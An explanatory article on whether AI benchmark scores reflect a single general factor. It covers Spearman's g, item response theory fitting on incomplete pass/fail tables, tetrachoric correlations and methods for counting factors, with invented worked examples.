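# Whether a Single General Factor Underlies AI Benchmark Performance

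## What a general factor is and what it would show

A benchmark is a collection of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises. Researchers run AI models on it and usually report one average score. Models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others, even when the content looks unrelated. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in human test scores more than a century ago, and many of them attributed it to a general factor, a single unobserved quantity that raises scores on every test.

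Invented scores for five AI models on four benchmarks, in percent of tasks passed, are enough to show the pattern:

| AI model | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 24 | 48 | 64 |
| C | 42 | 50 | 46 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 62 | 70 | 72 |
| E | 76 | 84 | 71 | 79 |

E comes first on every benchmark and D second. The order of the other three varies a little: B trails A on coding but beats C on science and reading. Whether the table supports the claim that E is the most able of the five depends on what "able" means statistically.

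### From scores to a factor

A score table, like this one, has a row for each AI model, a column for each benchmark and an average score in each cell. The averages come from a much larger pass/fail table with a column for each task, where a cell holds 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail, or nothing if nobody ran that AI model on that task. Averaging loses the record of which tasks each AI model passed. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, uses the individual passes and failures directly.

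Correlation measures how closely two columns move together. It runs from −1 (high on one means low on the other) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (the two columns rise in exact proportion). The four benchmarks above form six pairs, with correlations from 0.82 for coding and reading to 0.97 for mathematics and science. When all or nearly all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the strict version to AI models, requiring every pair of benchmarks to correlate above zero and counting only pairs for which at least five AI models have both scores. The minimum matters because real score tables have many gaps. The paper's own table, with 39 AI models and 14 benchmarks, has scores in only 42 percent of its cells.

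A factor is an unobserved quantity that a statistician infers from such correlations. The simplest statistical model has one factor, and it treats each score, once rescaled so that all benchmarks have the same average and spread, as a sum:

score = (loading of the benchmark) × (factor value of the AI model) + remainder

A benchmark's loading is how strongly it depends on the factor. The model requires the remainders to be unrelated across benchmarks, so the correlation between any two benchmarks must equal the product of their loadings. For example, benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72, and a clear departure from that is evidence against the model.

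A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variance (the spread between AI models) as one number can. Unlike a factor, it requires no assumption about what is left over. In the invented table, the first principal component weights the four benchmarks almost equally and captures 93 percent of the variance. Writers often use "loading" for components too, and "general factor" for a first component whose weights are all positive, so it helps to check which calculation produced a given figure.

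The "variance explained" by a general factor is the average of the tests' squared loadings on that factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) calculated it for 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. The squared loadings added up to 7.87, and dividing by 12 gives 66 percent.

The 93 percent figure mostly restates the average correlation rather than explaining it. With K benchmarks and an average correlation of r, the first principal component captures roughly (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. The invented table has four benchmarks and an average correlation of 0.91, which gives 93 percent. For the same average correlation, the component's share is larger when there are fewer benchmarks. At an average correlation of 0.5, it captures about 63 percent of the variance with four benchmarks and 54 percent with twelve. Even with four unrelated benchmarks,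 it would capture 25 percent.

### Spearman's schoolboys

The idea goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 paper, *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. In one of its experiments, 33 boys at a preparatory school listened to pairs of tones and wrote down which was higher. Spearman compared the results with the boys' standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, relying mainly on the 22 who took music lessons. All fifteen correlations among the six measures were positive, from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French.

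Spearman was more struck by the order of the correlations. Classics correlated more strongly than French with nearly everything else, French more strongly than music, and so on down the table with few exceptions. One factor with unequal loadings would produce this pattern, since each correlation would be the product of two loadings. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman put the correlation with general intelligence at 0.99 for classics, 0.86 for mathematics and 0.70 for music, and concluded that every kind of intellectual work draws on the same "fundamental function (or group of functions)". People still argue about whether it is one function or several.

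The pattern has held up in human test batteries, where the general factor, which psychologists call g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance, as Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) report in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. It also appears outside the Western samples on which most of the research rests. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a review by Warne and Burningham in which at least three quarters of the data sets yielded a single factor in the first analysis, and all but one of the others reduced to one in a second round. But according to the magazine, one factor in every data set need not be the same factor each time. There is some evidence that it is the same factor in people, at least across tests. Krakauer cites work in which independently built batteries gave general factors that correlated above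 0.95.

The figures are even higher for AI models. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between their 12 tests across 591 language models, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75 percent of the variance for 156 AI models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer reports a first component that explains 90 percent for 19 AI models on five benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives a lower average correlation, 0.56, for an earlier study of 29 AI models by Burnell and colleagues.

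These percentages come from different calculations on batteries of different lengths, so ranking them against each other or against the human range means little. Part of the gap with people probably comes from how the tests were designed. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests were very long, with a median of 300 tasks, and that long tests have less of the measurement error that weakens correlations. Their battery also had no spatial tests, which made it narrower than a full human one. Test length does not fully explain the strong correlations, though, since the average was still 0.63 on the six tests with 52 tasks or fewer.

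### A summary or a cause

The term g refers to two different things, which Krakauer calls psychometric g, a regularity in test scores, and psychological g, a single capacity in the mind that makes the scores correlate. Everyone who accepts the data accepts psychometric g in some form, while psychological g is a hypothesis about what causes it.

Conway and colleagues describe the same distinction by the direction of causation. If g is "reflective", it is a real attribute of the test-taker that causes performance. If it is "formative", it is a result of performance, as a consumer price index is a result of prices. Economists can use the index to forecast even though it doesn't cause prices. Human g likewise predicts school results, income and health, which is a good reason to measure it but weak evidence that a single capacity lies behind it.

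Spearman's own theory was reflective in a strong sense. *Investigating the Structure of the French WISC–V (WISC–VFR) for Five Age Groups* explains that the theory implies the general factor fully accounts for how the tests vary together. Among people with the same value of g, a good result in French would then not help predict the result in mathematics, a property statisticians call local independence.

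Data can meet the condition of local independence even if no single capacity underlies them. The positive manifold has other possible sources. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that different tests draw on overlapping samples of many small mental processes. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes another mechanism, mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another grow, as language and thought do. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* treats the positive manifold as the primary fact and general intelligence as one interpretation of it.

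### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI models have a general factor may mean any of the following:

- One number per AI model summarises its scores well (the summary claim).
- One factor reproduces the results up to noise, so that whatever it misses is chance (the reproduction claim).
- One underlying ability causes the results (the causal claim).

The invented table easily supports the summary claim, since the first principal component explains 93 percent of the variance. It supports the reproduction claim much less well. The first component alone predicts a coding score of about 37 for AI model B, which scored 24. If the coding benchmark has 1,000 tasks, chance in which tasks were included would typically move a score like B's by about 1.5 points, far too little to explain a shortfall of 13. B is bad at coding in a way that its overall level does not capture,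 and this can happen even when the first component explains 93 percent of the variance.

The same thing can happen with real data. Ilić and Gignac's parallel analysis, which counts only factors larger than random data would produce, indicated a single factor. But a statistical model with just that factor fitted their correlations poorly. The fit became acceptable only after they added a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and allowed three pairs of tests to correlate more than the factors alone would predict.

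The causal claim is even harder to establish. The five AI models could have four entirely separate skills, each of which improves only with its own kind of practice material, so that extra mathematics problems do nothing for coding. If the developers of D and E had more money than the rest and bought more material of all four kinds, the results could match the table above exactly, including the correlations and the 93 percent, without any ability common to the four benchmarks. The component would then reflect the developers' budgets.

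Cleaner data would not establish the causal claim. If B's coding score rose to the expected 37 and every other deviation vanished, a single factor would fit the scores perfectly, but so would the explanation about money. Distinguishing the two would require an intervention, such as giving A a large amount of extra mathematics practice and nothing else. The other three scores would rise along with the mathematics score if the practice improved a single shared ability, but not if the skills were separate.

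### AI models as a sample

AI models are an unusual population for factor analysis. Psychologists try to draw test-takers from a population that exists independently of the tests, but developers build AI models in sequence and design each one to beat the last. Krakauer notes that this inflates correlations between test scores across eras, since early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything.

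Suppose that in the invented table, models A, B and C came out in 2023 and D and E in 2025. Coding and reading scores correlate at 0.82 across all five models, but at only 0.02 among the three older ones. Three invented cases prove nothing about real AI models, but in general a gap between two generations can produce a high correlation that neither generation shows by itself.

Spearman had a similar problem with the ages of schoolchildren. In one series, the correlation between school standing and pitch discrimination was 0.45 before he corrected for age and 0.69 after. Age had hidden part of that relationship, but release date is more likely to exaggerate the correlations between benchmarks because it pushes every score in the same direction.

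AI models also descend from one another. Anyone can take a published model, train it a little further and upload the result under a new name, and thousands of people do. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 entries from Hugging Face, a public repository, and had 591 left after discarding withdrawn entries and near-duplicates. One filter compared names letter by letter and treated entries with similar names and equal size as duplicates. Their results barely changed between looser and stricter filtering, so outright copies probably don't explain them. This is weaker evidence against an effect from related models, because models with quite different names may still share an ancestor or much of their training text.

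Developers also tune AI models for the benchmarks they know the public will look at. Krakauer describes the result as a feedback loop that psychological testing lacks, in which laboratories optimise against known benchmarks and the designers of new benchmarks know what current AI models can do. A developer who prepares an AI model for ten well-known benchmarks at once will raise all ten scores together, regardless of what the benchmarks have in common.

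Researchers interpret this evidence in roughly three ways. Some hold that AI models differ mainly in one general ability, which all the benchmarks measure with varying precision. Others think there are several abilities, perhaps reasoning and stored knowledge, that usually improve together because developers work on all of them. On this view, closer analysis or training for one ability alone shows that they are distinct. Sceptics accept that the scores correlate and that a general factor can be calculated from them, but deny that this is evidence of a common ability, since shared training data, growing model size and overlapping task demands could produce the same results without one.

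## How one factor is fitted to an incomplete pass/fail table

The one-factor model for average scores is linear, so each extra unit of the factor adds the same amount to a benchmark score. A linear model doesn't work for the chance of passing a single task, because a straight line would eventually go below 0 or above 1. Item response theory instead makes the logit of that chance linear in the factor. The logit is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a pass, and it has no upper or lower limit. It is 0 when p is 50 percent, 1 when p is about 73 percent and 2 when p is about 88 percent.

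### The two-parameter logistic model

The usual version with one factor is the two-parameter logistic model:

logit P(AI model i passes task j) = a_j θ_i − b_j

Here θ_i is the ability of AI model i, a single number that applies to every task. The discrimination a_j is how steeply the chance of passing task j rises with ability, and it corresponds to the loading for average scores. The difficulty b_j shifts the whole curve, so a higher b_j lowers every model's chance of passing.

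If a task has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, an AI model with ability 0 has a 50 percent chance of passing it, and one with ability 1 has a 73 percent chance. If the discrimination were 3, the chance for the AI model with ability 1 would be 95 percent, so the task would separate the two much more sharply. If the discrimination were 0, all AI models would have the same chance of passing, and the task would be useless for comparing them.

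Many papers write a_j(θ_i − b_j) instead. The curves are the same, but b_j is then the ability at which the chance of a pass is 50 percent. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, warn that b_j becomes unstable when the discrimination a_j is close to 0, because computing b_j means dividing by a_j.

The model also assumes local independence: once θ_i is known, each result is a separate toss of a weighted coin.

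### One factor can produce rank 2

Suppose three AI models have abilities −1, 0 and 1, and three tasks have discriminations 1, 2 and 1 and difficulties 0, 1 and −1. The logits are:

| Ability | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No single row-times-column pattern reproduces this table, because its rows are not multiples of one another. Adding the difficulties back gives the rows (−1, −2, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 1), which are all multiples of (1, 2, 1). So the table of logits has rank 2, but it has rank 1 without the task intercepts (the −b_j). The second pattern is the list of difficulties, which can't be an ability because it is the same for every AI model.

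In general, K abilities give a table of logits with rank K after the intercepts are removed and up to K + 1 before. With one ability, the full table has rank 1 only in special cases, such as when every task has a 50 percent chance of being passed at the same ability level. A table of rank 2 can therefore come from a single factor, so a researcher who reports a rank needs to state whether the analysis first subtracted each task's (or benchmark's) level.

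The rank also depends on whether the table holds logits, probabilities or pass/fail results. Converting logits to probabilities is nonlinear, and turning probabilities into passes and failures adds chance, so an actual pass/fail table almost never has an exact low rank. *Refactor Analysis* (Hardy, 2026) takes one-dimensionality to mean that a single row-times-column product approximates the pass/fail table itself, up to one rescaling of the whole table. This test is direct and demanding, but the product has no separate term for difficulty, so a table produced by one ability can still fail it if the tasks differ a lot in difficulty.

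### Fitting the model step by step

The fitting procedure looks for the abilities, discriminations and difficulties that make the observed results most probable. It scores each candidate set by the log-likelihood:

sum over observed cells of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

In each cell, y is the result (1 or 0) and p is the factor model's probability of a pass. A confident wrong prediction adds a lot to the sum, while a confident right one adds almost nothing. The sum leaves out empty cells, so they don't have to be filled in or counted as failures.

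Takayama and Shimizu use alternating estimation:

1. Start with rough values, for instance from pass rates.
2. Hold the tasks' parameters fixed and find the best ability for each AI model.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and find the best discrimination and difficulty for each task.
4. Reset the scale, as explained below.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Steps 2 and 3 are easy because each is a set of small logistic regressions. The whole problem is harder because the model multiplies two unknowns, discrimination and ability. The procedure can settle on a solution that is only locally best, and Takayama and Shimizu note that convergence doesn't rule this out.

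Marginal estimation treats the abilities as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve. It first estimates only the tasks' parameters, averaging over the abilities an AI model might have, and then estimates each model's ability. Adding an AI model therefore doesn't add a parameter to the first step, but the results depend on the assumed distribution. A third option is to put a prior distribution on every parameter and sample combinations of values that fit the data. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) did this for a table of AI models' results on software, machine-learning and office tasks.

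Psychologists developed these methods for tests with many people and few questions, whereas AI tables tend to have few AI models and many questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools across 18,000 simulated conditions modelled on six benchmarks. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and task parameters when there were few AI models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common, and the second arises because a typical sample mixes a cluster of weak older AI models with a cluster of strong new ones.

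The precision of the estimates depends on how many AI models and tasks the table contains. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in a task's parameters shrank with the square root of the number of AI models, and the error in an AI model's ability shrank with the square root of the number of tasks. A table with 50 AI models and 5,000 tasks therefore gives fairly precise estimates of ability, if the statistical model is right, but very uncertain estimates of each task's discrimination. Testing the same AI model again doesn't reduce that uncertainty much, because it adds no new row to the table.

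#### What the ability estimate rewards

At the best-fitting ability, θ, the sum of an AI model's passes, each weighted by the task's discrimination, equals the sum expected under the factor model. Two AI models with the same number of passes on the same tasks can therefore get different abilities if one failed tasks with higher discrimination. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, warns that this easily leads to misreadings. Switching from accuracy to θ changes the definition of capability as well as the method.

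Takayama and Shimizu show the effect on the high-school government questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. When they plotted ability against the average probability each AI model gave to the right answer, the models formed several curved bands, and most models in the upper band descended from one company's model, Mistral. When they weighted the average by discrimination, the bands merged. They point out that this happens because of how the procedure calculates ability, and is not evidence that the families no longer differ.

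#### Origin, unit and sign

The data can't determine the scale on which ability is measured. Adding 5 to every ability and raising each difficulty by 5 times its task's discrimination leaves all the predicted chances unchanged. So does doubling every ability and halving every discrimination, or reversing the sign of both. The researcher therefore has to choose an origin (often an average ability of 0), a unit (often a standard deviation of 1) and a direction (higher means more passes). An ability of 1.2 then describes only an AI model's position relative to the others in the sample. Liu and colleagues made their scale meaningful beyond the sample by relating task difficulty to the time people need for the same tasks.

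The choice of direction is harmless, but many procedures also forbid negative discriminations. Takayama and Shimizu did this when they fitted each MMLU subject separately, and the best permitted value was exactly 0 for 3,697 of the 14,042 questions, including 121 of the 270 in high-school mathematics. On those questions, models with higher estimated ability did no better or did worse. If a fit rules out negative discriminations, finding positive ones is therefore no evidence that all tasks depend on ability in the same direction.

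### A worked example

This pass/fail table covers four invented AI models and five tasks, with some gaps:

| AI model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Pass rate | Ability, first round | Ability, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | | | 67% | −0.29 | −0.33 |
| R | | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.52 |

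To keep the arithmetic short, we set every discrimination to 1 and subtract θ²/2 from each AI model's log-likelihood. The subtraction penalizes extreme abilities and has the same effect as assuming beforehand that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The fit starts with all abilities at 0. The best difficulty for each task is then minus the logit of its pass rate, which gives −0.69 for task 2 (two passes in three attempts), −1.10 for task 3 (three in four) and 0.69 for tasks 4 and 5 (one in three). With those difficulties fixed, the best ability for each AI model equals the number of tasks it passed minus its predicted number of passes at that ability. Solving this equation for each AI model gives the first-round abilities in the table. A few more rounds barely change them, and the difficulties settle at −0.87, −1.15, 0.85 and 0.85.

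Q and R have the same pass rate, but the fitted model places R well above Q because R's tasks were harder. On tasks 2 and 3, the model predicts 1.33 passes for Q, which passed one, 0.33 fewer than predicted. On tasks 3, 4 and 5, it predicts 1.60 passes for R, which passed two, 0.40 more than predicted. The model also predicts the missing results, with a 24 percent chance that Q would pass task 4 and a 78 percent chance that R would pass task 2. Filling all the gaps with these predicted chances would give Q an average of 49 percent and R an average of 76 percent.

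Task 1 had no influence on any of this, because everyone who attempted it passed. The fit can always improve by making the task easier still, so its estimated difficulty falls towards minus infinity, the predicted chance of a pass approaches 100 percent, and passing it doesn't raise any AI model's estimated ability. A task that everyone fails is equally uninformative about ability, because its estimated difficulty rises towards infinity and the predicted chance of a pass approaches zero. Researchers often drop such tasks. On one cybersecurity benchmark, for example, Liu and colleagues kept only the tasks that at least one AI model had solved, because the difficulty estimates for the others would have been unreliable. But a task that every AI model fails this year becomes informative as soon as a stronger one passes it.

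An AI model that passes every task creates the same problem in the other direction, because without a penalty its estimated ability would be infinite. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) recommends prior distributions because they pull extreme estimates back to finite values. For a task like task 1, a prior that keeps the difficulty finite also keeps the predicted chance of passing below 100 percent, so P, Q and S would gain a little estimated ability for passing it, while R, which was never given it, would not.

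When the discriminations can vary, task 2's grows without limit. P, the weakest AI model, failed the task, while Q and S passed it. This separates the models perfectly, so a steeper curve always fits better. The same happens with task 4, which S passed and P and R failed. Four AI models are too few to estimate a task's discrimination. Larger samples reduce the problem, but it persists for tasks that only one or two AI models pass or fail, where the penalty largely determines the estimate.

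### What the empty cells assume

Leaving an empty cell out of the sum is safe if knowing that it is empty wouldn't help predict the missing result once the abilities and difficulties are known. But real gaps often follow a pattern. Truong and Koyejo give the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that has grown over time. Its table of 72 AI models and 1,055 problems is 88.8 percent full because developers ran older models on earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. These gaps are by design rather than random, and their pattern carries information about ability because newer models tend to be more capable.

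Gaps of this kind do limited harm when each AI model has its own ability parameter, as the example with Q and R showed. They do more harm in marginal estimation with one bell curve for all AI models, which pulls a model with few results towards the average of a population it may not resemble. In either case, old and new AI models need to have some tasks in common. Otherwise, nothing in the data connects the two halves of the table, and the abilities in one half could all move up by 3 without worsening the fit.

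Selective reporting, where a cell is empty because of the result it would have shown, is more serious. If Q's developer had withheld the failure on task 3, Q's estimated ability would rise from −0.33 to about 0.25 with the task difficulties held fixed, and no calculation on the remaining cells could show that a failure had been withheld.

Simulations offer limited reassurance about results that are missing in a biased pattern. *BRIDGE* randomly deletes cells from a table that was only 51 percent full, which tests how the estimates cope with less data but not with biased gaps. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulates biased gaps and large differences in difficulty, and reports that item response theory gives correct results where simple averages do not. However, its simulated data came from the two-parameter logistic model itself, so the comparison shows what happens when that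 model is correct. The paper acknowledges this and leaves open whether real benchmarks meet the assumption.

### Why correlations between tasks mislead

The older way to look for factors is to compute the correlation between every pair of tasks and analyse the resulting matrix. With pass/fail data, the ordinary correlation coefficient (often called phi in this setting) can produce spurious factors.

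Suppose 10 percent of AI models pass a hard task, 90 percent pass an easy one, and a single ability fully determines both results. Every model that passes the hard task then also passes the easy one, so 10 percent pass both. If the results were independent, 9 percent would pass both. The covariance is the difference, 0.01. Each task has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so the correlation is 0.01/(0.3 × 0.3), or about 0.11. This is the highest correlation possible with those pass rates, whereas two tasks that each have a pass rate of 10 percent can correlate at 1.

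Even when a single ability decides every pass and fail, tasks of similar difficulty correlate strongly with each other and weakly with the rest. Suppose 10 percent of models pass each of two tasks and 90 percent pass each of two others. The correlations are then 1 within each pair and 0.11 across pairs. The first principal component captures 56 percent of the variance and the second captures the other 44 percent. An analyst who didn't know how the data arose would probably report two abilities, one for easy tasks and one for hard tasks. Real results also involve chance, which weakens this pattern but doesn't remove it.

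This error is easier to make with benchmarks, because the tasks in one benchmark often have similar difficulty. A false difficulty factor can then look like a skill specific to that benchmark. Average scores have a milder form of the same problem. If AI models approach 100 percent on an easy benchmark before they improve on a hard one, the relation between the two scores is a curve. A correlation coefficient measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, so it understates the relation.

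### Tetrachoric correlation

Tetrachoric correlation is the standard remedy. It estimates the correlation between hidden continuous quantities, one for each task, instead of the correlation between the 0s and 1s. It assumes that each quantity follows a bell curve and that an AI model passes a task when its value for that quantity exceeds a threshold.

The analyst first uses each task's pass rate to set its threshold. Passing a task with a 10 percent pass rate, for example, requires a value at least 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Then, for each pair of tasks, the analyst counts the AI models that passed both, only the first, only the second, or neither, and finds the correlation that makes those four counts most probable. For the tasks with pass rates of 10 and 90 percent, no AI model passes the hard one and fails the easy one, so the estimated correlation goes to 1, as it should.

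Factor analysis of these correlations is closely related to item response theory, because a threshold on a bell curve gives almost the same probabilities as the logistic formula. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on more than 4,000 AI models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable AI models.

With few AI models, a single result can greatly change the estimate. Suppose only 20 models have attempted the two tasks. Two passed the hard one, 18 passed the easy one, and every model that passed the hard task also passed the easy one. The tetrachoric correlation is then 1. If one of the two models that passed the hard task had failed the easy one, the estimate would drop to about −0.6, and the tasks would look opposed instead of identical. Pairs with such lopsided pass rates are common in benchmarks.

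Takayama and Shimizu leave out any task that everyone passes or everyone fails, because its correlations with other tasks can't be estimated. They also add half a count when estimating thresholds, to avoid infinite values. Because they calculate the correlation for each pair of tasks separately, the resulting matrix can be impossible, meaning that no set of real quantities could have all those correlations at once. They replace such a matrix with the nearest possible one before examining the components.

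They also compared two sets of MMLU data. The small set records whether each of 79 AI models passed or failed each question, and the large set records the probability that each of about 6,480 models gave to the right answer. On 491 high-school psychology questions, the typical gap between the estimated correlations and those a single factor implies was 0.46 in the small set and 0.07 in the large one. The sets differ in both sample size and type of data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. But a researcher who had only the small set could easily have taken the gap of 0.46 for evidence of several abilities.

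Tetrachoric correlations also assume a bell curve. They can be wrong, even in a large sample, if the sample combines a weak old generation with a strong new one and so has two humps. Hardy's alternative, the quadrant correlation, doesn't make this assumption. For pass/fail data, it is the share of AI models with the same result on both tasks minus the share with different results. Hardy found that it reconstructs tables better than the usual coefficients. For the hard and easy tasks above, however, it is −0.6, because 80 percent of the AI models pass one and fail the other. Differences in difficulty affect it even more than they affect phi, which may help in reproducing a table but is a drawback in counting abilities.

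### Counting the factors

#### Eigenvalues

The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix measure how much variance each principal component captures, and they add up to the number of tasks. Analysts look for a sharp drop after the first few. Takayama and Shimizu report the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second for each MMLU subject. The ratio is 12.7 for high-school psychology and 1.7 for abstract algebra, which suggests that a single dimension describes the psychology results much better than the algebra results.

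The size of the first component by itself is a poor guide to whether there is only one ability. Takayama and Shimizu simulated 100 AI models with a single ability attempting 100 tasks. The first component captured 100 percent of the variance in the exact chances of a pass, but only 49 percent when passes and failures were drawn with those chances, even with tetrachoric correlations. So with a single ability, the first component may capture no more than about half the variance in a pass/fail table of that size, and the rest isn't necessarily a sign of other abilities.

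#### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis sets a threshold for the drop in eigenvalues. The analyst shuffles the results within each column, which keeps every task's pass rate but removes all relations between tasks, and computes the eigenvalues again. After repeating this many times, the analyst treats a component as real only if its eigenvalue exceeds nearly all of its shuffled counterparts. Takayama and Shimizu show an example from a simulation with one ability and a mixture of pass/fail and probability data, in which only the first component met this threshold.

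The shuffling method rules out only chance. It doesn't screen out a false difficulty factor, because that isn't a chance pattern. It also doesn't screen out a cluster of AI models that share an ancestor, because shuffling breaks up that cluster along with every other pattern in the table.

Parallel analysis can also miss a real factor when the first one is very strong. Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, so the first eigenvalue must be at least 9.0, which leaves at most 3.0 for the other eleven components. Shuffled data would give a second eigenvalue a little above 1. If the analysis uses eigenvalues of the full correlation matrix, as here, a second factor must therefore explain over a third of the remaining variance to be counted. Finding only one factor in such a battery is weak evidence against a second.

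#### Fit indices

Fit indices measure how far the observed correlations are from those that a proposed set of factors implies. They start from a misfit statistic, χ², which is about as large as the degrees of freedom (df, the number of correlations minus the number of parameters estimated) when the proposal is right. Two are especially common:

- RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, is √((χ² − df)/(df × (N − 1))) for N AI models, or 0 if χ² is below df. Analysts usually want it below about 0.06.
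- CFI, the comparative fit index, is the share of the excess misfit, χ² − df, that the proposal removes compared with a baseline in which nothing correlates. Analysts usually want at least 0.95.

When tasks are strongly correlated, the baseline model for CFI fits very badly, so a single factor can remove most of the misfit and still explain some pairs of tasks poorly. Both indices also treat the rows as independent, although many leaderboard entries are related. Hardy and colleagues point out that this makes the evidence look more precise than it is.

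Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the leaderboard's six benchmarks, computing the RMSEA of each and how accurately it predicted held-out results. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out results |
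|---|---|---|
| One factor per benchmark, unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Benchmark factors that correlate freely | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General factor plus unrelated benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The structure with the best RMSEA was among the worst predictors, and the one with the worst RMSEA tied for best predictor. A flexible structure can fit chance patterns in the correlations that don't recur in new results. To check for this, Hardy and colleagues refitted each structure after randomly assigning the tasks to benchmarks. Any advantage that remains comes from the structure's flexibility, not from the benchmarks.

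An index for the whole table also can't show where a factor structure fails. To find where, Hardy and colleagues examined pairs of tasks whose results were still correlated after accounting for the factors, a violation of local independence. A few dozen near-duplicate questions could produce many such pairs without changing the RMSEA of a large table much.

Hardy raises a more basic objection in *Refactor Analysis*: the analyst chooses a type of correlation, fits a factor to the resulting matrix, and then judges the fit on that same matrix. A good result may only show that the chosen correlation suits a one-factor description. The same objection applies to explained common variance, the first factor's share of the variance that tasks have in common. Across 200 public data sets, Hardy found that such measures were only weakly related to how well one factor recovers the actual responses.

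#### Held-out cells

In held-out prediction, the analyst hides, say, 20 percent of the filled cells in the pass/fail table, fits the model to the rest and predicts the hidden results. If adding a second factor improves the predictions, it has probably picked up a real pattern, and if it makes them worse, it was fitting noise. Truong and Koyejo report that factor models typically reach an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97 on randomly hidden cells across benchmarks.

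Those figures are less impressive than they look, because differences in task difficulty alone can produce a high AUC. Suppose half the tasks have a pass rate of 90 percent, the other half have a pass rate of 10 percent, and all the AI models are equally able. Predicting from the task's pass rate alone gives an AUC of 0.90, even though there is no ability factor. The useful measure is how much the first factor raises the AUC above a baseline that uses only each task's pass rate, and then how much each further factor adds.

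Single hidden cells are also easy to predict because closely related results remain visible. The table may still show how the same AI model did on a nearly identical task, or how a near-copy of that model did on the same task. Hardy argues that hiding cells one at a time therefore overstates how well a factor carries over to new AI models and new tasks.

#### Holding out rows and columns together

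A stricter test splits the AI models into two groups and the tasks into two groups, which divides the table into four blocks. It then hides the block containing the first group of AI models' results on the first group of tasks. Hardy's version estimates those AI models' positions from their results on the other tasks, and the hidden tasks' loadings from the other AI models' results. It multiplies the two to predict the hidden block, then repeats the procedure for the other blocks. If two near-duplicate tasks are both in the hidden group, an AI model's result on one can no longer be used to predict its result on the other.

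How the analyst forms the groups determines what the test can detect. If the analyst splits tasks at random, every benchmark has some visible tasks, so a skill specific to one benchmark can still help with the prediction. Hiding entire benchmarks tests whether the factor extends from one benchmark to another. Splitting AI models at random puts closely related models on both sides, which only a split by family or release date prevents. Truong and Koyejo list several such splits, including training on AI models released before a cutoff and testing on later ones.

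To estimate the ability of new AI models, Truong and Koyejo first fit the task parameters without those models' results. They then freeze the parameters and estimate each new model's ability from a limited number of its results. This prevents the new models from influencing the scale used to measure them.

Block tests need a lot of data. In a table with many gaps, some blocks may be nearly empty, and a factor that affects only a few tasks may improve the average prediction too little to notice. Even when one factor predicts hidden blocks as well as two or three do, the test supports the claim that one factor can reproduce the results, but not the claim that a single general ability causes them, since differences in developers' budgets could produce the same pattern.

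## The case for one general factor

The case for one general factor rests largely on researchers having found a single dominant factor each time they looked, across different leaderboards, years and benchmarks. Ilić (2023) describes a "unidimensional, highly stable" factor of general intelligence in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, interprets its own correlations as evidence of "a common factor driving AI capabilities". The same AI models also mostly lead in mathematics, coding and reading. Proponents argue that if these were separate skills, developers with different priorities should have produced models that lead in one and lag in the others.

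### Ilić's two studies

Two estimates of the factor's size, 85 percent and 66 percent, are easy to confuse because they come from studies that share an author and use the same leaderboard.

| | Ilić, preprint | Ilić and Gignac, published version |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 1,232 (the whole leaderboard) | 591 (near-duplicates removed) |
| Tests | 22 | 12 |
| Average correlation | 0.84 | 0.73 |
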